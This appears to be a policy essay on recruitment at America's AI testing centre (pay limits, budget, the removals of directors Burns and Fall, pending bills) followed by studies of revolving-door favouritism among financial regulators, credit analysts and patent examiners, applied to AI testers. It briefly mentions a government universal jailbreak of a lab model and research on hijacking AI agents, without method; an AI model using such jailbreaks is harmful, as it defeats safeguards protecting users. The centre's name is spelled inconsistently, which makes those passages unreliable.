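America's CAISI can pay its best engineers about as much as Britain's AISI pays, and it has an office in San Francisco, close to the people it most wants to hire. Yet it has less than a third of AISI's staff, and by autumn 2026 none of its teams was hiring. A small budget and repeated changes of leadership seem to have limited its recruitment more than its salaries have.

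### Pay, hiring powers and location

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, uses its own pay system in place of the ordinary fifteen federal grades. It sorts jobs into five broad bands for each type of career and links pay to performance. Managers therefore have more room to offer strong recruits a good starting salary, up to a limit of $197,200 in 2026.

NIST adds a supplement to basic pay for the cost of labour in each area. The supplement is 33.94 percent in Washington, according to NIST's 2026 chart for the city, and 46.34 percent in San Francisco, according to its chart there. An engineer with basic pay of $110,000 would earn about $147,300 in Washington and $161,000 in San Francisco. But the same ceiling on total pay applies in both cities. An engineer with basic pay of $147,200 would almost reach it in Washington. In San Francisco the same engineer would earn about $215,400 with the full supplement,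 but the ceiling reduces this by $18,200. The most senior testers therefore get nothing extra for living in the more expensive city, which is also where labs compete hardest for them.

In December 2025 NIST advertised for an AI research scientist at a salary of $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure was that year's pay ceiling and matched AISI's highest technical salary. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs at AI companies often receive twice as much.

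CAISI's San Francisco office gives it an advantage over AISI, because people at Bay Area labs can take a government job without moving. The work is normally in person, though NIST allows other arrangements for some kinds of collaboration. The citizenship rule reduces this advantage, because many Bay Area AI researchers come from other countries.

CAISSI has also been able to avoid much of the usual hiring procedure. Direct-hire authority lets a federal agency recruit without rating and ranking applicants when there is a severe shortage of candidates. NIST used it to look for a manager for CAISSI's partnerships with labs, and for research engineers and scientists on the Agent Security team, which studies how attackers can hijack or mislead AI agents.

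For the partnerships vacancy, for example, applicants send a résumé of no more than two pages, and reviewers ignore anything beyond that. Human resources staff check the résumés against the minimum qualifications and send the manager everyone who meets them. The manager can choose any of these applicants, without giving military veterans the preference they normally receive. Applicants may also answer four written questions, which nobody scores, and must certify that they did not use a language model to answer them.

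Direct hire resembles the class approvals that let AISI appoint specialists without a full competition, but CAISI still advertises the job, so outsiders are more likely to hear about it. Managers can still favour a friend who is qualified, because they don't have to rank the applicants.

The same vacancy offered little job security. NIST could extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition, but it could also impose a one-year trial period. At the end of the trial, the employee loses the job unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". The agency may consider its own needs and the efficiency of the federal service as well as performance, so a good engineer could lose the post because priorities had changed.

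In February 2025, when the Trump administration was considering layoffs at NIST, Fortune (2025) reported that most staff at its AI institute were still on probation, which usually lasts a year in federal jobs. New organisations are especially exposed to cuts that target probationary staff because nearly everyone in them is a recent recruit.

### A $10 million budget and no vacancies

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ because some leave out a loan. ABC News gives its allocation as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology, and is spreading it over two years. Transformer includes half of the loan in its total of about $15 million for 2026, so it found that AISI had almost six times as much money as CAISI.

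The loan can pay for computing or a short project, but it is poorly suited to a permanent salary because a manager who used it to hire an engineer would need to find the money elsewhere two years later.

Transformer reported in July that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI, which gives a rough upper limit on CAISI's size. If AISI had about 200 staff, the total in its June advert for a director, CAISI had fewer than 67. Using the older AISI count of around 250 raises the limit to 83.

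If CAISSI has 60 employees who earn $160,000 on average, their salaries total $9.6 million. That is nearly all of its annual appropriation, before health insurance, pensions, offices or computing. Another organisation may pay some of these staff, so the actual total could be lower. Still, the centre can't hire many more engineers on this budget, even at current salaries. If it spent the whole $10 million on salaries of $500,000, it could employ 20 people.

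All six of the centre's teams had stopped hiring by 30 September 2026, when NIST last updated the centre's careers page. The teams cover agent security, cyber security, chemistry and biology, frontier models, the use of AI in workplaces, and partnerships with labs. Researchers could still apply to the workplace team through a National Academies fellowship programme, which takes applications in February and August.

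By September, CAISI had no vacancies, although it had earlier told applicants that candidates were in severely short supply. An empty careers page doesn't prove there is a crisis, since AISI also had almost no open technical jobs that autumn. But CAISI is much smaller, and an Associated Press report carried by ABC News says it has lost staff.

OpenAI has asked policymakers to give more money and support to CAISI, which tests the company's models. A lab can benefit from government testers, who may find security flaws before an attacker does. It may also prefer a voluntary federal partner to stricter state rules. OpenAI's support therefore shows that the company finds the centre useful or at least tolerable, but it is weak evidence of whether the centre is an effective check on the company.

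### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to lead the centre, then still called CAISI. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, more recently, Anthropic, and had studied how people can supervise AI models more capable than themselves. People who think the government should compete with the labs for staff want recruits like him. He had reportedly given up valuable Anthropic shares to take the job.

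The White House stepped in to remove the director four days after he started, according to Transformer. Transformer describes him as highly respected and reports that people attributed the decision partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic. The Associated Press also reported that he was hired and fired within days.

The Commerce Department described the episode differently. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had "decided to move in a different direction". It had selected Chris Fall instead. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the paperwork and checks for new employees when the department made this choice. Her article originally said that Burns would leave the centre, but its publisher, The Daily Signal, later removed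 that wording.

The disagreement may be partly about wording. Someone can start work before the paperwork is complete. If that person is then let go, colleagues would see a dismissal, while the department could call it a change of plan. The accounts differ more seriously over who made the decision and why. The department's statement didn't mention Anthropic or the White House.

The reported motive is believable because Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security". Despite this dispute, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model that only about 40 organisations could access.

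In August Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, demanded the specific reasons for Burns's removal. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), he wrote that many people believed Burns was removed because of hostility to Burns's former employer. Khanna asked Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to reply by 1 September. The letter is an opposition politician's summary of press reports and adds no new evidence about the motive.

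Concern about a conflict of interest would have been a better reason to reject Burns, since the director would oversee tests of models from Anthropic and its rivals. But officials knew where he had worked when they chose him, and they could have turned him down before he left Anthropic if they thought the conflict was too serious. The centre also doesn't exclude former lab employees in general. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July.

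### Chris Fall and the acting director

Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He was an experienced science administrator with no reported ties to an AI lab, which made him a safer choice for a White House suspicious of Anthropic and for anyone worried about staff moving between labs and government. He took over in late April and resigned about three months later. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) first reported his resignation on 20 July.

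The Commerce Department confirmed Fall's departure that day without giving a reason, according to The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). An official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. In April, however, a department spokesman had introduced Fall to Mitchell as "the next Director" and praised the scientific leadership he would bring, but did not mention a short stay. Khanna wrote in his letter that public reporting indicates the White House ousted Fall too. Other accounts describe a resignation, so his case is much weaker evidence of political interference than Burns's.

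Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, became acting head of the centre less than a month after becoming director of NIST. Axios' *Scoop* reported that he had been reviewing candidates for several weeks and that the department expected to name a permanent director in the coming weeks. In November, more than three months later, the department still had not named one.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of the Burns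 affair. If so, even a permanent director might have had limited control over it.

Closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and money, as some people think, and AISI has benefited from its links to the prime minister. But losing three senior people would hurt a small organisation, and a scientist considering the director's job would want to know who was really in charge.

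The centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, served for a year. She left in February 2025, soon after Trump returned to office (Insurance Journal, 2025). The longest-serving of the directors chosen in 2026 has stayed for three months. This turnover matters to engineers too, because a new director can end projects or change what the centre may publish, as the administration did in June when it stopped the centre from releasing its assessments.

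### Who bears the cost of a failed appointment

A researcher who leaves a lab for the government bears most of the cost at the start, in forfeited shares, while the benefits of the new job, such as influence and interesting work, arrive over several years. If the government withdraws the job in the first week, the researcher has lost the shares and gained almost nothing. The government loses little by comparison, since it can appoint somebody else the same day.

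Burns's case adds the risk of early dismissal, which a higher salary does little to offset. Suppose a researcher would forfeit $900,000 of shares by joining the government, which offered an extra $100,000 a year to compensate. Ignoring tax and any change in the share price, the extra pay would cover the loss after nine years, but a researcher dismissed after four days would have received only about $1,100 of it. An applicant who thinks early dismissal is a real possibility needs some protection against it more than a slightly better salary.

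The risk also depends on which lab an applicant comes from and on that company's relations with the president. Someone leaving Anthropic in April 2026 had more to fear than someone leaving OpenAI, but such relations can change within months. A White House objection to a former employer is much harder to predict than a rule requiring officials to sell shares, which applicants can find out about in advance.

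The danger is greatest for directors, because politicians pay more attention to them than to the engineers who run tests. Burns's removal may therefore have had little direct effect on junior recruitment. No good figures exist on how many lab researchers decided against applying because of it. Senior researchers probably took notice, though, because they have the most shares to lose and the field is small enough for many of them to know Burns.

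The government could cheaply reduce the risk by getting every necessary approval, including the White House's, and completing ethics checks before asking a candidate to resign from a lab. The partnerships vacancy requires a financial disclosure within 30 days of starting, by which time a recruit from a lab has already resigned. The government could also guarantee several months' pay if it withdrew the job for reasons unrelated to the candidate's conduct. This wouldn't replace forfeited shares, but it would shift some of the cost of a withdrawn offer to the government.

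### Pay exemptions at financial regulators

Congress has exempted whole agencies from the ordinary pay scale before. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s destroyed hundreds of American lenders that specialised in mortgages, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act in 1989. Among other things, the act let several bank regulators set their own pay, including the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It also required the regulators to consult one another and seek comparable pay and benefits, so that they would not outbid each other for the same examiners.

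The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, stayed on the ordinary federal pay scale. Its lawyers and accountants could earn more within the government by moving to a bank regulator. In a 2002 report on the SEC's workload, Congress's auditor, now called the Government Accountability Office, found that about 1,000 people, a third of the staff, had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among attorneys, accountants and examiners averaged 15 percent in 2000, more than twice the rate in similar federal jobs.

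In January 2002 Congress allowed the SEC to match the bank regulators' pay. Turnover stayed below its 2000 level in the following years, but the auditor found that it had already fallen by six percentage points, to 9 percent, in 2001, so the raise can't have caused that drop. The collapse of technology shares had made private jobs scarcer, which probably persuaded some staff to stay. The higher pay may well have helped to keep turnover down when the market recovered, but comparing turnover before and after the raise can't separate the effect of pay from that of the job market.

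The effect of the 1989 law is also hard to isolate, because regulators were cleaning up after a banking crisis at the time and a recession soon followed. The clearest conclusion from these agencies is that a regulator on the ordinary pay scale was losing experienced people while others nearby paid more for the same skills, and that Congress thought the problem serious enough to extend the exemption.

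Higher pay did not solve the SEC's hiring problems. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the commission received money for many more staff but struggled to fill the jobs quickly. Federal agencies could already hire lawyers without the usual competitive process, but not accountants, economists or examiners. In 2003 Congress passed another law to let the SEC hire people in those three professions faster. The British AI incubator had similar trouble hiring.

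Unlike the SEC in 2002, CAISSI has already had a fast hiring route, but it lacks money and can't pay above the federal ceiling. An exemption from that ceiling might therefore help it more than the SEC's helped accountant hiring, if Congress also funded the salaries.

Funding for higher salaries isn't guaranteed. Banks pay fees to the regulators that supervise them, so the Comptroller's office can raise salaries without asking Congress for an annual appropriation. The SEC does need an appropriation, and the president's first budget request after the 2002 law included no money for the new pay scale. CAISSI also depends on Congress. Charging labs for tests would give it a steadier income, but while testing is voluntary, a lab could avoid the fee by refusing the test.

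The financial exemptions also aimed for less than private-industry pay. The SEC wanted only to match what other regulators paid. CAISSI has no comparable group of American AI regulators to match, and its pay ceiling is far below what labs pay. Raising 20 senior salaries from $197,200 to $300,000 would cost about $2.1 million a year, a fifth of its appropriation, and those 20 people would still earn well below the industry median that Salvador and colleagues cite.

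A pay exemption could still be worthwhile even if it doesn't attract the people who care most about money. It only has to persuade those who are tempted by the work but can't quite afford the pay cut, perhaps because they have children or a San Francisco mortgage. Nobody knows how many such people there are, which is a good reason to start with a few posts and see who applies.

### Bills in Congress

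Salvador and colleagues point out that no statute authorises the centre. An administration can therefore rename it, change its duties or close it more easily than it could an agency that Congress established. This makes a job there less secure, even for someone who does excellent work.

The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the centre's current role into law and authorise $20 million for it. The House science committee considered the bill in the last week of June 2026. According to Transformer, some lawmakers wanted to authorise much more, but a procedural rule blocked their amendments because the House Appropriations Committee had set a $20 million ceiling.

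The increase would give the centre $5 million more than its 2026 total. The technology-fund loan runs out after two years, and the centre would otherwise fall back to $10 million, so the increase would then provide an extra $10 million a year. If each additional engineer cost $300,000 a year in salary, benefits, office space and computing, that would pay for about 33 engineers. However, an authorisation only sets how much Congress may provide, and appropriators would still have to supply the money each year.

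Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that with this funding the centre could continue similar work, "but maybe a little bit better". The legal footing might help recruitment more than the money, because candidates could be more confident that the centre would still exist in three years. But that footing would not have saved Burns's job unless the law also limited the White House's power to remove a director.

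The draft Great American AI Act, by House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million. It would also move the centre from NIST to elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it license private organisations to audit frontier models. Labs would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. The lawmakers had not introduced the full bill by July, and Democrats' objections to a provision overriding state AI laws had made it very unlikely to pass in that Congress. Obernolte and Trahan have tried to advance parts of it separately.

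Under a licensing system, private auditors could pay market salaries to the engineers who draw out a model's full abilities, while the centre employed a smaller group to check their work. The centre would still need some very good engineers, because less capable staff could approve poor audits. Private auditors would also have a conflict of interest, because the labs would be their customers.

The smaller bill calls for a study of whether the centre should leave NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, War or State, partly because Commerce exists to promote economic growth. The Department of Energy would have one advantage in recruitment because contractors run most of its national laboratories, which lets scientists there work on secret government projects without being on the federal pay scale. Moving the centre's existing staff to the department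 would not by itself exempt them from that scale.

The funding in these bills would not by itself raise the $197,200 pay ceiling. With more money, the centre could hire more people at its current salaries, but it would probably also need an exemption like the one Salvador and colleagues propose to attract a few senior researchers from labs.

### New York's frontier-AI office

New York is setting up its own office under the RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, so its staff will join a regulator that already examines large companies, handles confidential records and takes enforcement action. The department also charges the firms it supervises for the cost of supervision, a source of funding that CAISI lacks.

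New York's act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't set up a state laboratory to test models before release, so the state needs fewer of the engineers whom labs pay most. It can begin with lawyers, investigators and risk specialists, many of whom it could find in finance.

New York needs some engineers, because an experienced bank examiner may notice that a lab's incident report is evasive but miss a technical mistake in it. The state has only a few large developers to oversee, so it might manage with a handful of strong technical staff, but losing one or two of them to a lab would seriously weaken its oversight.

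## Evidence from financial regulators

Critics of the revolving door worry that a government tester who hopes for a job at a lab will go easy on it. Economists have looked for this kind of favouritism in other fields by examining how strict thousands of financial regulators, credit analysts and patent examiners were before they moved to industry.

Staff who left financial regulators were, on average, about as strict as their colleagues, or stricter. The clearest evidence of favouritism comes from studies of how staff treated the firm that later hired them. AI testers judge companies they might later work for, so these averages may not apply to them.

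### Two ways to earn a job in industry

The capture view predicts that officials will be lenient to win a future job in industry. On a rival view, industry pays for skill, so officials who want to leave have a reason to work harder and enforce the rules more strictly. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) bases its account of the two views partly on work published in 1995 by the economists Yeon-Koo Che and David Salant.

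In Che's model, an official can spend time learning the technical side of the job or building connections inside the agency, and chooses whichever future employers will pay for. Enforcement improves if law firms want people who understand the rules, because the official then studies the rules. The official networks instead if the firms want people who can influence former colleagues. An official may also do favours for a firm in the hope of being hired.

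Che also considered officials who learn nothing useful at the agency and whose ability employers can't observe directly. Employers judge these officials by their record, so the officials work harder to build a good one. The most able officials tend to leave, but the agency can still gain from allowing this, because everyone who hopes to follow them makes more effort. Salant's work similarly suggests that officials may enforce rules aggressively to show employers that they are competent.

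An example with invented numbers shows how either strategy can make sense. Suppose a bank examiner would earn an extra $200,000 in total by moving to industry, and is deciding whether to write a harsh report on one bank. The report would cut the examiner's chance of a job at that bank by five percentage points, but it would also show other banks that the examiner is good and raise the chance of a job at each of them by one point.

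With ten banks in the market, an examiner who writes a harsh report loses five points and gains nine, for an expected gain of $8,000. With four banks, the examiner gains only three points, for an expected loss of $4,000. If the report is confidential, the other banks never learn about it, and the examiner has an expected loss of $10,000 however many banks there are. If the other banks would rather hire someone pliable, a harsh report that becomes public hurts the examiner's chances with all of them.

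Officials who are strict to advance their careers don't always serve the public either. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, describe a version of the skill view they call "regulatory schooling". If banks pay for people who understand complicated rules, officials gain by making the rules complicated. An agency like this might look tough while its rules impose costs without protecting anyone.

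### Lawyers at the SEC

SEC staff often move into industry. Former staff who want to represent a client before the agency within two years of leaving must file a notice. The University of Chicago Booth School of Business cites a watchdog's count of 789 such notices over five years, some filed within days of departure.

deHaan and colleagues traced 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 196 were still at the SEC and 37 had gone to employers other than law firms. The remaining 31 percent had joined private law firms, many of which defend companies against the SEC. The study measured toughness in three ways: the damages the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings accompanied the civil case, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive personally.

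SEC lawyers who left for any law firm had differed little from their colleagues. They won larger damages in the cases that produced damages, but their cases were no more or less likely to involve criminal proceedings or charges against the chief executive. Those who joined firms with more experience of fighting the SEC had been clearly tougher while at the agency. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm that had defended about one of the cases in the sample, those who joined a firm that had defended two had won 28 percent higher damages. Their cases were also 6.8 percent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 percent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

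These firms had the most use for a lawyer who knew how the SEC worked, and they would also have gained most from a lenient one, so the result is good evidence that SEC lawyers did not generally trade leniency for jobs. It is striking partly because these lawyers had almost no prospect of joining the firms that sue companies on behalf of shareholders. They could do so in principle, but according to a ProMarket article, "the door between the SEC and the plaintiffs' bar does not revolve". Toughness apparently still helped their careers, or at least did no harm.

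Another explanation is that able lawyers both win more and get better offers. deHaan and colleagues tried to account for this by controlling for education, experience and each lawyer's estimated likelihood of leaving, and the results held. They add that the distinction may not matter for policy, since the public gets tough enforcement in both cases. But it would change the effect of a ban on such moves. If the prospect of a job makes people work harder, a ban would reduce the effort of lawyers already at the agency. If ability explains all of the results, the main harm would be that fewer able lawyers applied.

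The biggest weakness is that the data begin after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to help a future employer's client could do much more by talking colleagues out of bringing a case, and the SEC doesn't publish the names of companies it investigated but didn't charge. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the watchdog that counted the notices, made this objection to The New York Times. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court.

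deHaan and colleagues looked for indirect signs of this by examining cases with heavy press coverage, which lawyers would have found hard to drop, and found no difference in toughness. They did find some weaker outcomes among lawyers based in Washington, close to senior officials, and among lawyers who joined firms with many SEC alumni. Connections may matter more in those places. But the pattern appeared in only some of the outcomes, and the study ran enough of these comparisons that a few could have come up by chance.

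There is less evidence on people who move from industry into government. In a smaller dataset, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private law firms and those who didn't. Two older studies of the American broadcasting regulator found that commissioners with industry experience tended to support the industry more, but the effect of their experience is hard to separate from that of their party politics. Neither result is strong enough to show how a former lab researcher would treat an old employer.

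### Bank regulators

Lucca and colleagues collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for American bank regulators, and compared their job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions, such as orders to stop unsafe practices, in each state and year. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, fewer should have left for the private sector when their agency was being strict.

When enforcement was stricter, slightly more people left the regulators and many more joined. The link between enforcement and arrivals was about six times as strong as the link with departures. This fits the schooling view, in which people join to learn new rules and leave to sell what they know. But a strict agency probably needs extra staff anyway, and banks in trouble probably need extra help, so the same pattern could appear even if nobody joined or left for those reasons. The study measured how often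 agencies punished banks, which is weak evidence of whether officials made the rules too complex.

The study's more serious limit is that it couldn't connect an individual official's decisions to the bank that later hired that person. If a hundred examiners left during a crackdown after doing honest work, and a few others left after protecting one bank each, those few would have little effect on the totals. Lucca and colleagues call the test "admittedly naïve".

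Their figures on how long staff stay are more reliable. About 88 percent of people who joined a regulator in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with an estimated 64 percent of those who joined two decades later. Staff typically stayed six years, but those with higher degrees stayed about two years less than others. Staff tended to leave when the economy was doing well. AI labs want highly educated people and are hiring during a boom, so a public body that tests models should expect trouble keeping staff even if its testers are completely impartial.

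Under a 1994 law, federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many American banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. The bank can't choose who comes, and its condition doesn't affect whose turn it is, so researchers can make an unusually fair comparison of how strict the two sets of examiners are. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that the two gave the same bank, using inspections from 1996 to 2010.

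Federal examiners made 62 percent of the downgrades and state examiners made 38 percent. The gap was widest in the rating of a bank's management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Banks were also more likely to fail in states whose examiners were more lenient relative to federal ones, which suggests that leniency contributed to the failures but doesn't prove it.

To test whether the revolving door explained the gap, Agarwal and colleagues measured the share of each state's examiners who later found a job in finance. The states with the highest shares were stricter, whereas they should have been the most lenient if examiners were going easy on banks to win jobs. The researchers concluded that the revolving door explanation had no support, though in their 2012 draft they had said that capture could explain some of the differences between states.

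The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because it uses the share of examiners who move into finance as a measure of both their quality and their incentive to please banks. Examiners in a state with a high share may be better, and therefore stricter, but they may also have more reason to go easy on banks. If the first effect is larger, the test would miss the second. The measure is also an average for a whole state, so it can't show whether any individual examiner favoured a future employer.

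Agarwal and colleagues had better evidence for two other explanations. State examiners were more lenient when the local economy was weak, presumably because strict supervision might reduce employment and lending. States that spent less of their budget on training, or had fewer experienced examiners, were also more lenient. Evidently, an agency's priorities and lack of skill can make it lenient regardless of its staff's career plans.

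Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied what happens to firms that hire former regulators. Their sample covered 2001 to 2015. According to the summary in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, it included 994 listed financial firms, 31 percent of which had at least one director or senior executive who had worked for a financial regulator.

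When a firm announced a hire from one of its regulators, its share price rose that day by an average of 0.6 percent relative to its industry. That could mean investors expected favours or better management. The changes that followed support the second explanation. In the next quarter, firm-specific swings in these firms' share prices fell by about 7.5 percent of their average level. The firms also reduced their debt and tended to pay out less in dividends. None of this happened when a firm hired from an agency that didn't regulate it.

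Shive and Forster found little sign that firms received fewer or smaller penalties in the two years before and after a hire. But they could see only public enforcement, and concluded that any exchange of favours was at least "not flagrant". Everyone in the study was also already a senior executive when they entered it. A bank may hire a former senior regulator to reduce its risk-taking but hire a junior examiner for other reasons.

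### Credit analysts and patent examiners

Credit analysts work for private agencies, but like AI testers, they assess the product or finances of a company that cares a great deal about the result and might offer them a job.

Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016), in *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, studied analysts who left rating agencies for firms they had rated. They compared each analyst's ratings with those that other agencies gave the same firms, before and after the period in which the analyst might have been seeking a job. Analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before moving, but there was no evidence that they inflated those of the other firms they rated. Investors could also learn less about the firms' credit quality from the inflated ratings.

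In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) estimate that the effect was modest, about a tenth of the standard deviation in ratings. The ratings also became less informative. This counts against the possible objection that an analyst who knows a firm well enough to work there has good reasons to think highly of it, since the ratings should then have become more informative.

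Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found both kinds of behaviour in the same people. She linked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of complex securities (such as bundles of loans) issued between 2000 and 2009. About 27 percent of the analysts later joined a prestigious investment bank whose deals Moody's rated, and 13 percent joined one whose deals they had personally rated.

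She judged accuracy by how much Moody's later had to correct a rating. A separate team made these corrections, so analysts couldn't protect their own record. Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 5.5 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of the banks. Optimism did not improve an analyst's chances in general, but analysts who were optimistic about a particular bank's deals were more likely to get a job there.

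Kempf also estimated how much the prospect of a job made analysts try harder. She used sudden changes in the banks' demand for staff, and the departures of analysts who had started at Moody's in the same year but rated other types of security. Both should affect an analyst's chances of leaving but not their ability. When those chances rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38 to 44 percent. This is the best evidence that the prospect of a job can improve work, and it comes from an agency where ratings were public and someone else later checked them. ProMarket reports that even there, analysts became worse at rating their future employers during their last year at Moody's.

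Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners is the strongest evidence that government officials favour future employers, because it is so detailed. The US patent office decides whether to grant patents, and many of its examiners leave to join the law firms that file applications. Within each technical specialism, the office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random. Letters between the office and the law firm name both the examiner and the firm. Supervisors must approve junior examiners' work, but they are busy and mostly approve it with little scrutiny.

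In data on more than a million patent applications, examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6 percent more patents to firms that later hired them. An examiner who would normally approve 60 out of 100 applications would approve about 68 to 71 if they came from a future employer. Examiners also granted 6.2 to 11 percent more patents to other firms in the same postal district as their future employer.

This could mean that examiners were trying to please firms they might want to join, or that they liked certain firms for honest reasons and later went to work for them. Two further tests make the second explanation less likely. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near the university where they had studied, an area where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the patent office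 did not.

The extra patents seem to have been worse. Later inventors cited patents granted to an examiner's future employer 21 to 27 percent less often than other patents. If examiners had granted the extra patents because they recognised good inventions from firms they knew well, those patents should have been cited more often.

The capture and skill views can both apply to a single decision. A law firm might want to hire a patent examiner who approves weak patents if the examiner also shows skill in doing so. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Tabakovic and Wollmann compare this to an academic referee who identifies a paper's weaknesses in a sophisticated way and then recommends it anyway, which pleases the author and makes the referee look clever.

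Tabakovic and Wollmann found no evidence of explicit deals, and examiners may just have been following an unspoken custom. They also don't conclude that the government should restrict where examiners can work after they leave, because a restriction might put off good applicants or remove a reason to work hard.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. An examiner who is strict with nine banks and soft on the tenth will look strict on average, so researchers can detect favoritism toward a future employer only if they know which bank later hired the examiner.

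| People studied | What the researchers compared | Could they match decisions to the future employer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC lawyers | Outcomes of cases already filed | Only loosely, through the law firms defending the cases | As tough as colleagues, or tougher |
| Bank regulators | Staff moves and enforcement | No | Slightly more departures in strict periods |
| State bank examiners | Ratings and average moves in each state | No | Stricter where more examiners moved |
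| Financial firms' executives | Firms before and after a hire | Yes, but only through public penalties | Less risk, little sign of favours |
| Credit analysts | Ratings of the same firm by other agencies | Yes | Inflated ratings for future employers |
| Moody's analysts | Ratings and later corrections | Yes | More accurate overall, but optimistic about the banks that hired them |
| Patent examiners | Individual decisions on applications | Yes | More patents, of lower quality, for future employers |

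The three studies that could closely match individual judgements to a future employer all found favouritism. They aren't a fair sample of such research, and none covers a financial regulator. But they are a good reason not to read the SEC and bank studies as proof that officials treat future employers like everyone else.

In *Revolving Elites*, Cox and Thomas (2019) reviewed the research on the SEC's enforcement staff and called it inconclusive. Newer work hasn't settled the question. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang traced the careers of senior federal regulators and found that those who moved between government and industry were more active regulators, which counts against the view that such moves lead to capture by industry. They think these officials are building skills and a reputation for later private jobs. But the study covers senior officials, whose overall records are easy to see, and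 an official's total output of rules would not show whether one company had received gentler treatment.

Brezis and Cariolle view the same kind of skill less favorably. They studied the 20 biggest diversified American banks and found that the five largest were more likely to hire the regulators with the most "bureaucratic capital", roughly the knowledge and contacts that make a former official valuable. Even if all those officials had been strict in office, hiring them would give the biggest banks more influence than their rivals. Kempf's analysts, the SEC lawyers and these officials all went through the revolving door, but the public has a different reason to care about each. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) similarly criticizes both sides of the debate for treating the revolving door as a single practice.

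The visibility of an employee's work also seems to matter. SEC lawyers put their names on court documents, and law firms can read how their cases ended. Moody's analysts issued public ratings that later events proved right or wrong. People in these jobs can build a reputation with employers they have never dealt with. A patent is public too, but its quality takes years to emerge and few employers would check it, while the law firm that receives the patent knows immediately whether the examiner was generous.

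### How AI testing compares

AI testers are in a similar position to the credit analysts and patent examiners who favoured future employers, because they may hope to join the company they test. A tough finding on a new model could delay that company's release. SEC lawyers usually had a less direct conflict of interest, since they prosecuted companies but went to work for law firms, so a tough prosecution didn't delay their future employer's own product.

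In the earlier example, an examiner with four possible employers lost $4,000 by writing a harsh report that everyone could read and $10,000 by writing one that only the affected company saw. AI testers are often closer to the second case because much of their work is confidential. The lab knows what they found and how tough they were, while its rivals may see only a short account in a system card. The ban on CAISI publishing its assessments also removed one way for its testers to prove their worth to anyone except the lab they were testing.

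Testers can show their skill in public through published research and through system cards, which sometimes credit a government body with finding a weakness. AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 would probably impress any lab that was hiring security staff. OpenAI also had reason to welcome it, because it is better to learn of such a method from AISI than from criminals. For this kind of work, the skill view seems right that the prospect of a lab job gives testers a good reason to find as much as they can.

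Judging whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is different from searching for jailbreaks. A tough judgement may force the lab to delay a release or pay for more protection, and it might take years to show that the tester was right. If the protection works, nobody may ever know. Patent examiners and credit analysts were lenient in this kind of decision, and the gap between state and federal bank examiners was widest where they had most discretion. A tester could search hard for jailbreaks and still give the lab the benefit of the doubt on a borderline threshold, and the lab would notice both the skill and the favour.

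Some features of AI auditing make favouritism harder. Teams usually write the reports, so one person can't decide the outcome as easily as a patent examiner can. AISI's practice of approving experiments in advance makes it harder to choose convenient tests afterwards. Elicitation is harder to protect, since a colleague may not notice if an auditor makes too little effort. A second team could repeat part of the work, much as a separate group at Moody's checked old ratings, but this would take up scarce specialists' time and the lab might object to longer access.

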